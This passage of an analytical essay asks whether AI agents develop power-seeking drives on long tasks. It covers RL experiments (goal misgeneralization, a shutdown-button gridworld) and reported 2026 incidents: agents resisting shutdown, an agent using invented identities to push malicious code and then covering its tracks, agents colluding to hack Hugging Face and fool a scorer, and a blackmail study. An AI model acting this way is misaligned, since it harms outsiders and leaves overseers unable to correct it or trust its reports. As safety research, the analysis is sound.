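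After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit kept the rival away for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, agents gained nothing from removing the rival and didn't become aggressive. Aggression was therefore an instrumental strategy that the agents learned mainly when it helped them collect more apples.

Agents fired at rivals even though the rivals could retaliate. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other from the game, which gave each some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fired at an aggressive rival got none. In many versions of the game, the agents faced a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Salib and Goldstein's model.

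Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents themselves. Agents that discounted the future less were more aggressive in the apple game, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later, as extra apples. They were also less cooperative in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves got more reward by catching their prey together. The effect of network size depended on the game. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in the apple game, where aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where cooperation was the harder skill. In both games, a larger network helped agents learn the difficult strategy that brought more reward, so the aggression in the apple game is not clear support for the worry that more capable agents will seek more control.

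### Keys that became a goal

In the games so far, the agents mostly used their resources. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that kept collecting a resource after the resource had stopped being useful. The agent moved through mazes that contained keys and chests. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, which used up one key, but earned nothing for collecting keys.

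During 200 million steps of training, the mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detours delayed its reward. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

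*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which returns to this game, explains why training didn't correct the mistake. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, an agent whose goal is only to open chests behaves similarly to one whose goal is also to collect keys. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, seven of the keys are useless, and the second agent wastes time collecting them. Training almost entirely on the first kind of maze therefore does little to teach an agent the difference between the two goals.

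This is the clearest example here of an agent pursuing a subgoal for its own sake, one of the three things that training might leave behind. The agent found its way to keys in mazes it had never seen, so it hadn't just memorized a route. It also kept collecting keys after it had enough, which it wouldn't have done if it were working out what would help it open chests.

Still, the drive was crude. The screen showed the agent's collected keys in a corner, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach those pictures instead of opening chests. It seems to have been attracted to things that looked like keys, with little understanding of what keys were for. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it would have collected another resource that opened chests equally well.

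The same paper contains the CoinRun experiment, in which an agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. One part of the agent chose actions and another estimated how well things were going, and the two parts had learned different goals. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it did so all 114 times it got there. So it can be a mistake to assume that a trained network has a single goal. The researchers also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for the coin. Adding a few mazes with spare keys to the training might have helped the key collector in the same way.

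### One off-switch and two learning algorithms

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test about shutdown. An agent has to cross a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses one point per step. In half of the games, a square on its path freezes it until the game ends after 100 steps. The agent can take a detour to a button that disables this square. The reward function has no term for the button.

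*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the lengths of the two routes. The direct one takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if the agent isn't interrupted. The detour takes 12 steps and always earns 38. A frozen agent ends the game with −100, so ignoring the button earns on average

$$0.5 \times 42 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -29$$

Leike and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, using the same map and rewards. Only the agents trained with A2C learned to press the button.

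A2C learns from the results of its own behavior, including the games in which the agent froze. In effect it compares −29 with 38, so the detour is clearly better. Rainbow estimates what each action would be worth if the agent could carry out the best actions afterward. When the agent freezes, the game replaces the move it chose with a different one. If Rainbow records the replacement, the freeze never counts against the chosen move, so Rainbow compares 42 with 38 and ignores the button. The researchers had to change the program slightly so that it recorded the replacement move.

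Whether training creates resistance to shutdown can thus depend on how an algorithm assigns credit, even when the reward strongly favors resisting. But Rainbow isn't safe in general. In another test, the agent lost 30 points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor was present, and agents trained with either algorithm learned to take it when the supervisor was away. Rainbow's lack of resistance to the off-switch also doesn't carry over to the policy-gradient methods that developers often use for language models, such as GRPO, because these learn from the results of the agent's own behavior, as A2C does. Leike and colleagues note that a simple modification can sometimes make such methods safe to interrupt.

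The test makes interruption unusually common. If the square froze the agent with probability $q$, pressing the button would be worthwhile only if

$$38 > 42(1-q) - 100q$$

which means that $q$ must be above about 2.8%. A designer who interrupted agents in only one game out of a hundred would give even A2C no reason to learn to press the button. An owner who rarely replaces the shop agent might be protected in the same way, as long as the agent loses little when it happens and avoiding it isn't free. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the off-switch and several of the other grid tests with language models.

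### Why the drives stayed inside the game

These agents show that learned systems can acquire instrumental subgoals that nobody rewarded directly. But the subgoals had all helped the agents earn reward in training, and all concerned things inside the game. The hiders locked up ramps but never tried to get more computing power or to stop the researchers from ending a run.

This limit could come from the way the agents learned. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that an agent has tried and benefited from, so it has no direct way to make an agent seek unfamiliar kinds of power. The key collector learned to seek keys rather than resources in general, and experience building forts helped the hiders little when they had to build a shelter around something else. When Baker and colleagues added food that could appear over a wide area, the hiders ignored it and built a small fort for themselves.

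The limit could also come from the games. A hider can only move, grab and lock, and there is nothing outside the play area for it to seize. When a game left an unintended loophole, the agents often found it. Some rode on boxes, which was possible only because of a quirk in the movement rules. Some hiders escaped from the play area behind a shield of boxes, and other agents exploited errors in the simulated physics. The researchers had expected no new strategies after agents learned to lock the ramps, but two more appeared. On this view, agents in a larger world would have found more kinds of power, including some their designers had not thought of.

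The results support the second explanation when it comes to what agents can learn with continued training. Over hundreds of millions of games, agents learned a trick that surprised the researchers. The results support the first explanation when it comes to what a trained agent will do without more training, since none of these experiments shows an agent using a new kind of power the first time it becomes available.

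Researchers could test this by training hiders in a game where nobody can lock the ramps, then allowing locking and watching the first few games without further training. Hiders that reason about means and ends might lock the ramps almost at once if they understood what locking does, while hiders acting from habit would need more training. Baker and colleagues did something close to the first half of this test when they trained hiders on a simpler map where agents couldn't lock the ramp. The hiders learned to drag it into their room before blocking the doors, but they could have found this method by trial and error during training.

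Evidence of a drive for resources and power would be more surprising in a hide-and-seek agent trained only on its game than in a language model trained on text about many kinds of power.

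## What language-model agents do on long tasks

Soares predicted in 2023 that AI systems would show more wants, in the behaviorist sense, as they got better at long tasks. The best language models of that year could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. Models can now finish tasks that take about a working week. In 2026, some of them broke into real companies' systems or tried to deceive real people while working on a task, although nobody had told them to.

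### How long a task models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert would need. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

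$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human expert's time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model runs. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems are easy to divide among many workers. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

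*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Estimates of the doubling time are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time always changed by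 less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A working year is about 50 working weeks, or 5.6 doublings of one week, so on this trend models would reach year-long software tasks in about 20 months. They might still be unable to run the shop by then, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and models do worse on messier work. When METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, none of the designs was good enough. According to Faisal, OpenAI said in November that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees give them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. Faisal also cites the investor Ramez Naam, who calculated models' time horizons on real work inside two companies at an 80% success rate. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16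 at OpenAI, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

Soares's argument was about tasks in a large, complicated world full of surprises. Models have improved enormously since 2023, but least on that kind of task.

### Carrying on after a shutdown warning

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. As Thorstad describes it, they asked 13 leading models to solve a list of math problems and counted a model as resisting if it answered further questions when it should have been shut down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

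This result seems to support a link between ability and resistance, but Thorstad thinks most of the results for the other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also points out that no model had to do significant harm to continue, and he doubts we can learn much from the results about cases where the shutdown request and the reasons for it are both clear. Researchers at Google DeepMind had similarly replied that unclear instructions explain much of the effect. A model told both to finish a list and to accept shutdown has to guess which instruction matters more. The shop's owner in August could prevent this by writing that the handover comes first.

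The experiment also tells us little about long tasks, since a list of separate math problems is a short task by METR's definition.

### A real maintainer as an obstacle

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills by asking them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In July 2026, it ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Its *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took action against real people or organizations.

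| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

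AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. According to the fourth premise of Soares's argument, a person in the way is one more obstacle, and this agent treated the maintainer that way.

AISI gives several reasons to be careful with the result. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents sometimes went beyond the scope even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought models with alignment training would need such instructions. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. AISI also can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

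### Twelve hundred agents and a scorer

A much larger incident took place at OpenAI in the same month. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the findings of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents separate hacking exercises, which each was meant to do alone. Between July 7 and July 13, the agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal model that the investigators called "highly persistent".

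Within hours, the agents had found a general way to work out the answers, so they weren't looking for those. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would reject any answer they got by cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Other agents wanted credentials or shared infrastructure, which are resources in Bostrom's sense.

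OpenAI blames much of the incident on the agents' persistence. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, as quoted by Reece (2026), says that the agents rarely "gave up", even when tasks appeared impossible, and that some took bigger risks as they used more reasoning effort. The agents often knew they were doing something wrong. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), many recognized that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and most carried on. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were joining in. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

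The agents showed much less attachment to their own survival. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the joint projects often depended on agents willing to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something. Several volunteered, and their runs ended early. Bostrom had said that software has less need to survive if a copy with the same goal can carry on, but these agents had separate tasks. Cotra found that they often helped each other when it did nothing for their own tasks, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done. She describes the pressure they put on one another to make sacrifices as very human.

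Another case looks more like resource gathering. Developers quoted in *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* found that their agent had started mining cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning without being prompted to. They called this one of the "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. However, mining is a means to an end only if the agent can spend the currency on its task. If it can't, it is following a habit or copying something from its training text.

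### How the 2023 prediction has held up

Agents at OpenAI and AISI worked toward the same result for days and got around obstacles, including people, that nobody had prepared them for. This behavior is wanting in the behaviorist sense, and it appeared in models built to keep working on long tasks, as Soares said it would.

Christiano's rival account, in which trained systems want reward or something that goes along with it, fits the incidents at least as well. OpenAI's agents already had the correct answers and kept working to satisfy a scorer. Turner doubts that most cheating on tests shows a desire for reward, but that doubt is harder to apply to an agent that has the answer and keeps working for the grade. The tangled web of correlates in Soares's account could also include this goal, so the incidents don't show which of the two accounts is right.

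Nor do they establish that wanting grows with the length of the task. A longer task gives an agent more chances to do something unwanted, even if its tendencies stay exactly the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes this point about a model that the company had trained for long-running work. OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, paused access, and restored it in limited form after adding new evaluations and monitoring. If an agent has a probability $p$ of taking a harmful step at each message, its chance of taking at least one in $n$ messages is

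$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000 per message, a task of 40 messages goes wrong 0.4% of the time, and a year of running the shop, at 4,000 messages, goes wrong 33% of the time. To show that the drive grows with ability, researchers would have to find that $p$ itself is higher in more capable models that face the same choices. The AISI challenge comes closest, because it gave several models the same task, but it counted harmful runs rather than harmful steps.

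Cotra compares different dates rather than models. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent editing its tests or opening an answer file. By July, more than a thousand agents were running joint projects that outlasted any one agent's run. Such a large change is hard to attribute to extra messages alone, though the agents' unplanned ability to communicate could explain part of it.

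Serious cases also remain rare. After three incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during security tests, a fourth was discovered, and Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found no others as severe. The rate is tiny, but few of those transcripts will have involved both a task the model couldn't finish and a way into someone else's computers.

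### Whether errors become more coherent

If longer tasks bring stronger wants, an agent's mistakes should increasingly point in one direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests a competing idea, which the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023. It says that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, so that their actions are harder to explain by any single goal. The paper splits a model's errors over repeated attempts into two parts:

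$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is a tendency toward a particular wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency from one attempt to the next. The paper's measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the shop needs 100 units of stock. One agent orders 110 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Its squared bias is 100 and its variance is 400, so its incoherence is 80%. A second agent orders 130 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Its squared bias is 900 and its variance is 100, so its incoherence is 10%. The first agent's errors are mostly erratic, while the second's are what a drive to hoard would produce.

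The researchers found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more of their error came from variance. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers concluded that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

This counts against a simple version of Soares's prediction, though less than it might seem to. The measure is a share, so it can rise even while a model makes fewer errors of both kinds. It also depends on whether one records actions or results. If the shop agent locked the owner out by a different route in every run, its actions would vary a lot but the result would always be the same, and the behaviorist sense of wanting concerns the result. OpenAI's agents also had a message board that helped keep them consistent, because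 the next agent could pick up a project there after the last one had finished or lost track of it.

### Why most agents have held back

Agents stayed within bounds in 112 of AISI's 122 runs, even with the filters off and the internet open. This kind of restraint has at least four possible explanations, which predict different behavior on longer tasks.

One possible explanation for models' restraint is that developers have trained them to behave well. If so, restraint should last on long tasks to the extent that the training covers them. OpenAI's experience fits this. Its long-running model failed in ways that shorter tests hadn't covered, and the company then improved the model's alignment on long tasks. But developers also train models to get results, which can teach the opposite. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which models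 often learned to exploit without being told to. Whether models stay restrained may depend on which kind of training grows faster.

Another possibility is that models hold back because they imitate people, and most people don't hack strangers to finish an assignment. If so, models should also show human failings, and agents in the Hugging Face incident showed many, including giving in to peer pressure and excusing their actions because everyone else was doing the same. One agent stopped short of deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using its stolen access. Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. If Byrnes is right that reinforcement learning gradually replaces what a model learned by imitation, this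 restraint should weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning to improve models at long tasks.

Agents may also show restraint just because extra power wouldn't help with their tasks. An agent fixing a bug in a self-contained program gains nothing from a second server or a stranger's password. If so, agents should misbehave mainly when ordinary methods look hopeless, as they did at both OpenAI and AISI. In terms of the alignment tax, these agents thought they had no safe plan, or only a poor one, and many acted like the bargainer who accepts harm if the gain is large enough. As tasks lengthen, money, access and time become more useful, so extra power should help more often. A more capable model will find fewer of today's tasks impossible, but developers tend to give each new model harder ones.

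The remaining explanation is that models recognize tests and behave well in them. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) put models in charge of a fictional company's email, where the models learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. In another, it did so in 55.1% of the runs where it had written that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it had written that it was in a test. If this pattern is general, tests understate the problem, and longer and more realistic tasks should reveal more of it.

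Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. A model that thinks a network is simulated has little reason to avoid harming it. Such harm would be rarer if models were better at telling tests from real work, but the blackmail result suggests that the same skill would make tests less informative.

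The evidence doesn't yet distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine Mythos 5 runs, and AISI published its own analysis at the same time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they realized they were being evaluated. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) raises a similar doubt about good scores on alignment benchmarks, since training may only have taught models to game them.

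An owner could vary these factors separately in the shop by making the profit target easy or nearly impossible, offering the agent a useful or useless password, and comparing shops that look like tests with shops that don't. If the agent's restraint depends on whether power would help it meet the target, it should fail mainly when the target is hard and the password is useful. If its restraint depends on recognizing tests, the agent should behave worse in the realistic shops, however hard the target is.

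### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risks from the company's own models. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Its listed limitations include the possibility that models recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low".

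METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions.

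The review gives another reason why nothing catastrophic has happened, which is that an agent might attempt something very harmful and fail. The AISI agent tried to deceive a maintainer and got caught. OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own behavior but had little success in the transcripts that the investigators saw. Greenblatt reports that these agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, since they directed their efforts at the scorer. Cotra thinks they could easily have been more careful if they had been targeting people.

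She considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She also thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. One reader asked how such an operation would then take over the world, since most of the routes they could think of, such as a sudden robot coup, seemed out of reach that soon. Another thought "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, because hiding information and influencing the evaluator can just be useful ways to complete a task. This is close to the original argument for instrumental convergence, which didn't require an agent to want power for its own sake.

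Of these explanations, limited ability is the one that will stop being reassuring soonest. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year.

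## What competent people and organizations show

Long tasks are new to AI systems, but people have always done them. Someone who becomes a surgeon, builds a bridge or brings up a child works toward the same goal for years despite obstacles. This is wanting in Soares's behaviorist sense, and people do it partly by predicting the results of their actions. Yet very few of them try to rule a country.

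Many surgeons are competent at long tasks and happy with their salary and their garden, so such competence doesn't give every mind a drive for unlimited power. But these surgeons don't refute the more cautious claim that competence brings the drive unless something holds it back. To learn anything about AI from them, we need to know what holds people back and whether an AI would have it too.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, thinks the main obstacle to seeking power is the effort and resources it takes. In her 2022 essay for AI Impacts, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she looks for gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival, and uses her own goal of a good romance as an example. Ruling the universe would probably help, and she would accept it if it took no effort, but it would take so much that it makes no sense as a step toward finding a partner. Grace grants that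 taking over would be easier for an AI, but asks whether it would be so much easier that a laughable plan becomes the best one.

People do pursue power on a smaller scale. They save money, gain qualifications and try to keep their jobs, much as Bostrom's list predicts. In Thorstad's terms, the human record supports a modest version of Goal Pursuit and counts against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, at least for people.

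### How widely people want wealth and power

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. According to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the possible answers ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the top amount would have made them the richest person in the world. In 86% of the countries, most people wanted $10 million or less. But between 8% and 39% of people, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get, and they tended to value power more than the others.

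Some economists objected that earlier research on Americans had found human wants to be insatiable. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno reply that this research relied on highly selective subsets of a survey of 11,865 people. But people answering Bain and Bongiorno's own question may misjudge what would satisfy them. Someone who imagines being content with $10 million might want more after getting it.

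People also rank power low among their values. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared ten types of value, counting wealth as part of power. Power came last and benevolence first in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, among about 14,000 teachers in 56 nations, and among about 19,000 students in 54. But respondents rated how important each value was as a guiding principle in life, which is closer to rating final goals than instrumental ones. A person could put power last and still seek it to protect their family.

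Economists have tried to isolate the wish for power as an end in itself. In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) found two ways of dividing money between two strangers that a participant liked equally well. They then asked what the participant would pay to choose between the two divisions instead of leaving the choice to someone else. The choice didn't affect the participant's own earnings, so anyone who paid wanted to be the one deciding. Of 1,514 people in six countries, 41.4% were willing to pay, 39.8% were indifferent and 18.8% would pay to avoid choosing. On average, those who wanted the power would give up 8.2% of their money for it.

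An earlier experiment found a smaller group. In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2017) let one player either accept $12.30 for both players or pay to set the other's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30. About 28% of players paid for this power but wouldn't pay for the result they had chosen when it was later offered as a fixed package. When a computer would pick the other player's earnings at random, almost nobody paid just to start the draw.

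A sizable minority of people have a taste for power even when it gets them nothing. Evolution may have produced this taste because power helped our ancestors survive and raise children. If so, it is an example of a learning process making an agent want a useful means for its own sake, like the keys in the maze game. The taste is usually weak, however, and giving up 8% of a small payment is very different from seeking to rule.

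### The wish to be free of other people's control

Much of the wish for power may be a wish for autonomy. In 2016 the psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues published nine studies from Europe, the United States and India. People wanted more power when they experienced it as freedom from others, but not when they experienced it as influence over others. Gaining autonomy, unlike gaining influence, satisfied the desire for power.

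*Does Influence Beget Autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers) pooled data from 796 people, including 205 Americans and 181 Indians from the 2016 research. Most participants wrote about a time when they controlled others, didn't control others, were free of others' control or were under it. They then rated how much control they had had over what happened to them. The table gives the differences in these ratings in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

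| Memory | Compared with | Difference in autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling others | Not controlling others | 0.15 (−0.47 to 0.77) |
| Controlling others | Being under others' control | 1.41 (0.78 to 2.04) |
| Being free of others' control | Being under others' control | 2.10 (0.84 to 3.37) |
| Controlling others | Being free of others' control | −0.70 (−1.29 to −0.11) |

People felt much freer when they controlled others than when others controlled them. Having control over others didn't clearly make them feel freer than lacking it, though the interval for that comparison is wide enough to include a fairly large effect. Remembering power is also a poor substitute for gaining or losing it. Still, the results suggest that a person controlled by someone else has more to gain from power than a person who is already free.

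Other studies support this. In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) had people bid for the right to make a choice that affected two players. A dislike of interference best explained the behavior of 56% to 77% of participants, and there was only weak evidence of a taste for power. Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* describes research by Ena Inesi and colleagues in which people with plenty of choice sought power less. Univers' *Power is not addictive* reports a survey of about 1,000 highly educated magazine readers in which top managers wanted power less than other people did. Lammers and his colleagues attribute this to the freedom such jobs bring, but a single survey can't rule out that top managers differed from the start or were less willing to admit to wanting power.

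This is less reassuring for AI than it sounds. A person can gain a good deal of autonomy from savings or a senior job without taking anything from anyone, but an AI agent works under its owner's control. If the shop agent picked up the human wish for autonomy from its training text, it would have a reason to change the passwords in August even if it didn't want to control anybody.

### Firms that settle for good enough

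In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people and organizations rarely look for the best possible option, because they can't compare them all. Instead they satisfice, which means they choose an option that is good enough. A manager who needs a supplier, for example, sets an aspiration level for price and reliability and takes the first supplier that meets it.

One reason to stop early is that searching costs something, and a short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each new supplier's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and finding one costs $c$ on the same scale. If the best supplier so far has quality $a$, one more search improves on it by an average of

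$$\int_a^1 (x-a)\,dx = \frac{(1-a)^2}{2}$$

Searching stops being worthwhile when this falls to $c$, which happens at

$$a = 1-\sqrt{2c}$$

At a cost of 0.02, the manager should accept any supplier with a quality of at least 0.8. If the cost is a hundred times lower, the threshold rises to 0.98. Simon doubted that people make such calculations, but an AI that can easily consider thousands of plans has less reason than a busy manager to accept the first decent one.

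Simon also expected aspiration levels to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. A person or company that satisfices may therefore want more after an easy success, so satisficing slows the pursuit of resources but doesn't permanently limit it.

Richard Cyert and James March applied similar ideas to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a company as a coalition whose members want different things. The sales department, for example, wants plenty of stock, while the finance department wants less money tied up in it. The company sets several targets and attends to them at different times instead of combining them into one goal. It searches hard for new methods mainly when it misses a target. In good years, much of the surplus goes to higher pay, extra staff and easier working conditions.

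On this account, a successful company doesn't keep looking for more power, but a struggling one may look for it urgently. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in July 2026 resembled the struggling company, since they mostly broke in when ordinary methods seemed hopeless. Cyert and March also observed that companies would rather make the future more predictable, through contracts and industry customs, than forecast it. This gives companies modest control over their surroundings, and they do it even when they aren't maximizing anything.

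### Companies that kept expanding

Some companies expand even when it costs their owners money. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen wrote about free cash flow, the money a company has left after paying for every project that earns a sufficient return. Shareholders would benefit most if the company paid this money out to them, but managers often prefer to spend it on growth, because a larger company gives them more resources to control and usually higher pay.

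Suppose shareholders could earn 10% a year elsewhere, and their company pays $100 million for a business that will earn $8 million a year forever. The business is worth only $80 million to them, so they lose $20 million, while the managers get to run a larger company. Jensen's examples included American oil companies that had grown rich from high oil prices. They spent heavily on unprofitable exploration and bought retailing and office equipment businesses.

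Jensen thought debt would help, because managers can't spend money they owe to lenders. Pay and supervision can also change what managers do. Pikulina and Tergiman cite evidence that good corporate governance reduces how much money controlling shareholders can extract, but they doubt that any institution could remove the pleasure some managers take in power. The equivalent danger for the shop's owner is an agent that opens a second shop because its training rewarded growth, when the owner only wanted $40,000 from the first.

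Grace accepts that corporations seek power and challenges the case for AI catastrophe by rewriting it with corporations in place of AI systems. In her version, corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable, and their goals, such as higher revenue, differ from what people value. They can do far more than any individual, so together they should eventually take control of the future. People see problems with corporations but rarely expect them to end humanity, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

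A defender can answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, and that corporations are less intelligent and less coherent than a superintelligent AI would be. Grace replies that the original argument should then mention these differences and show that they matter. That is a fair demand, and a defender can partly meet it with the first difference. If a company's leaders wanted to poison a city, they would need employees to help, and some of those employees would probably call the police. A company staffed by copies of one AI wouldn't have this safeguard if the AI approved of the plan.

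*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that corporations are the wrong comparison because the largest risks should come from the most powerful organizations, and the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Governments have fought world wars and built enough nuclear weapons to destroy most cities. Their record makes the comparison with human organizations less comforting, though governments haven't ended humanity either.

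The English and Dutch East India Companies also behaved like conquering states, though they first sought territory and armed force as means to profit. Elizabeth I chartered the English company in 1600 to trade in Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes there. By the early 1800s it had an army of about a quarter of a million men. The Dutch company killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands in 1621 to gain control of the nutmeg trade.

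Other chartered companies never ruled the places where they traded. The Muscovy Company traded with Russia and the Levant Company with the Ottoman Empire, both far too strong for the companies to conquer. The merchants in Moscow and Constantinople probably weren't kinder than those in Bengal. This suggests that whether a company could take power mattered more than its goals, although a few companies are a small sample.

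Greenblatt was more hopeful in the 2023 discussion of Soares's post, where he pointed out that an organization can achieve long-run goals even if the parts that do the work don't share them. A railway company may take ten years to build a line, with welders who want their wages and surveyors who want accurate maps. Like the welders, a language model that the shop's software queries step by step could contribute to a long-run goal without having that goal itself.

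But a system like this may still be unsafe as a whole. The East India Company's directors in London often opposed new conquests because wars were expensive, but their officials were months away by ship and could win fame and money by fighting. The company gained an empire partly because these officials were pursuing their own careers.

### Four possible reasons for restraint

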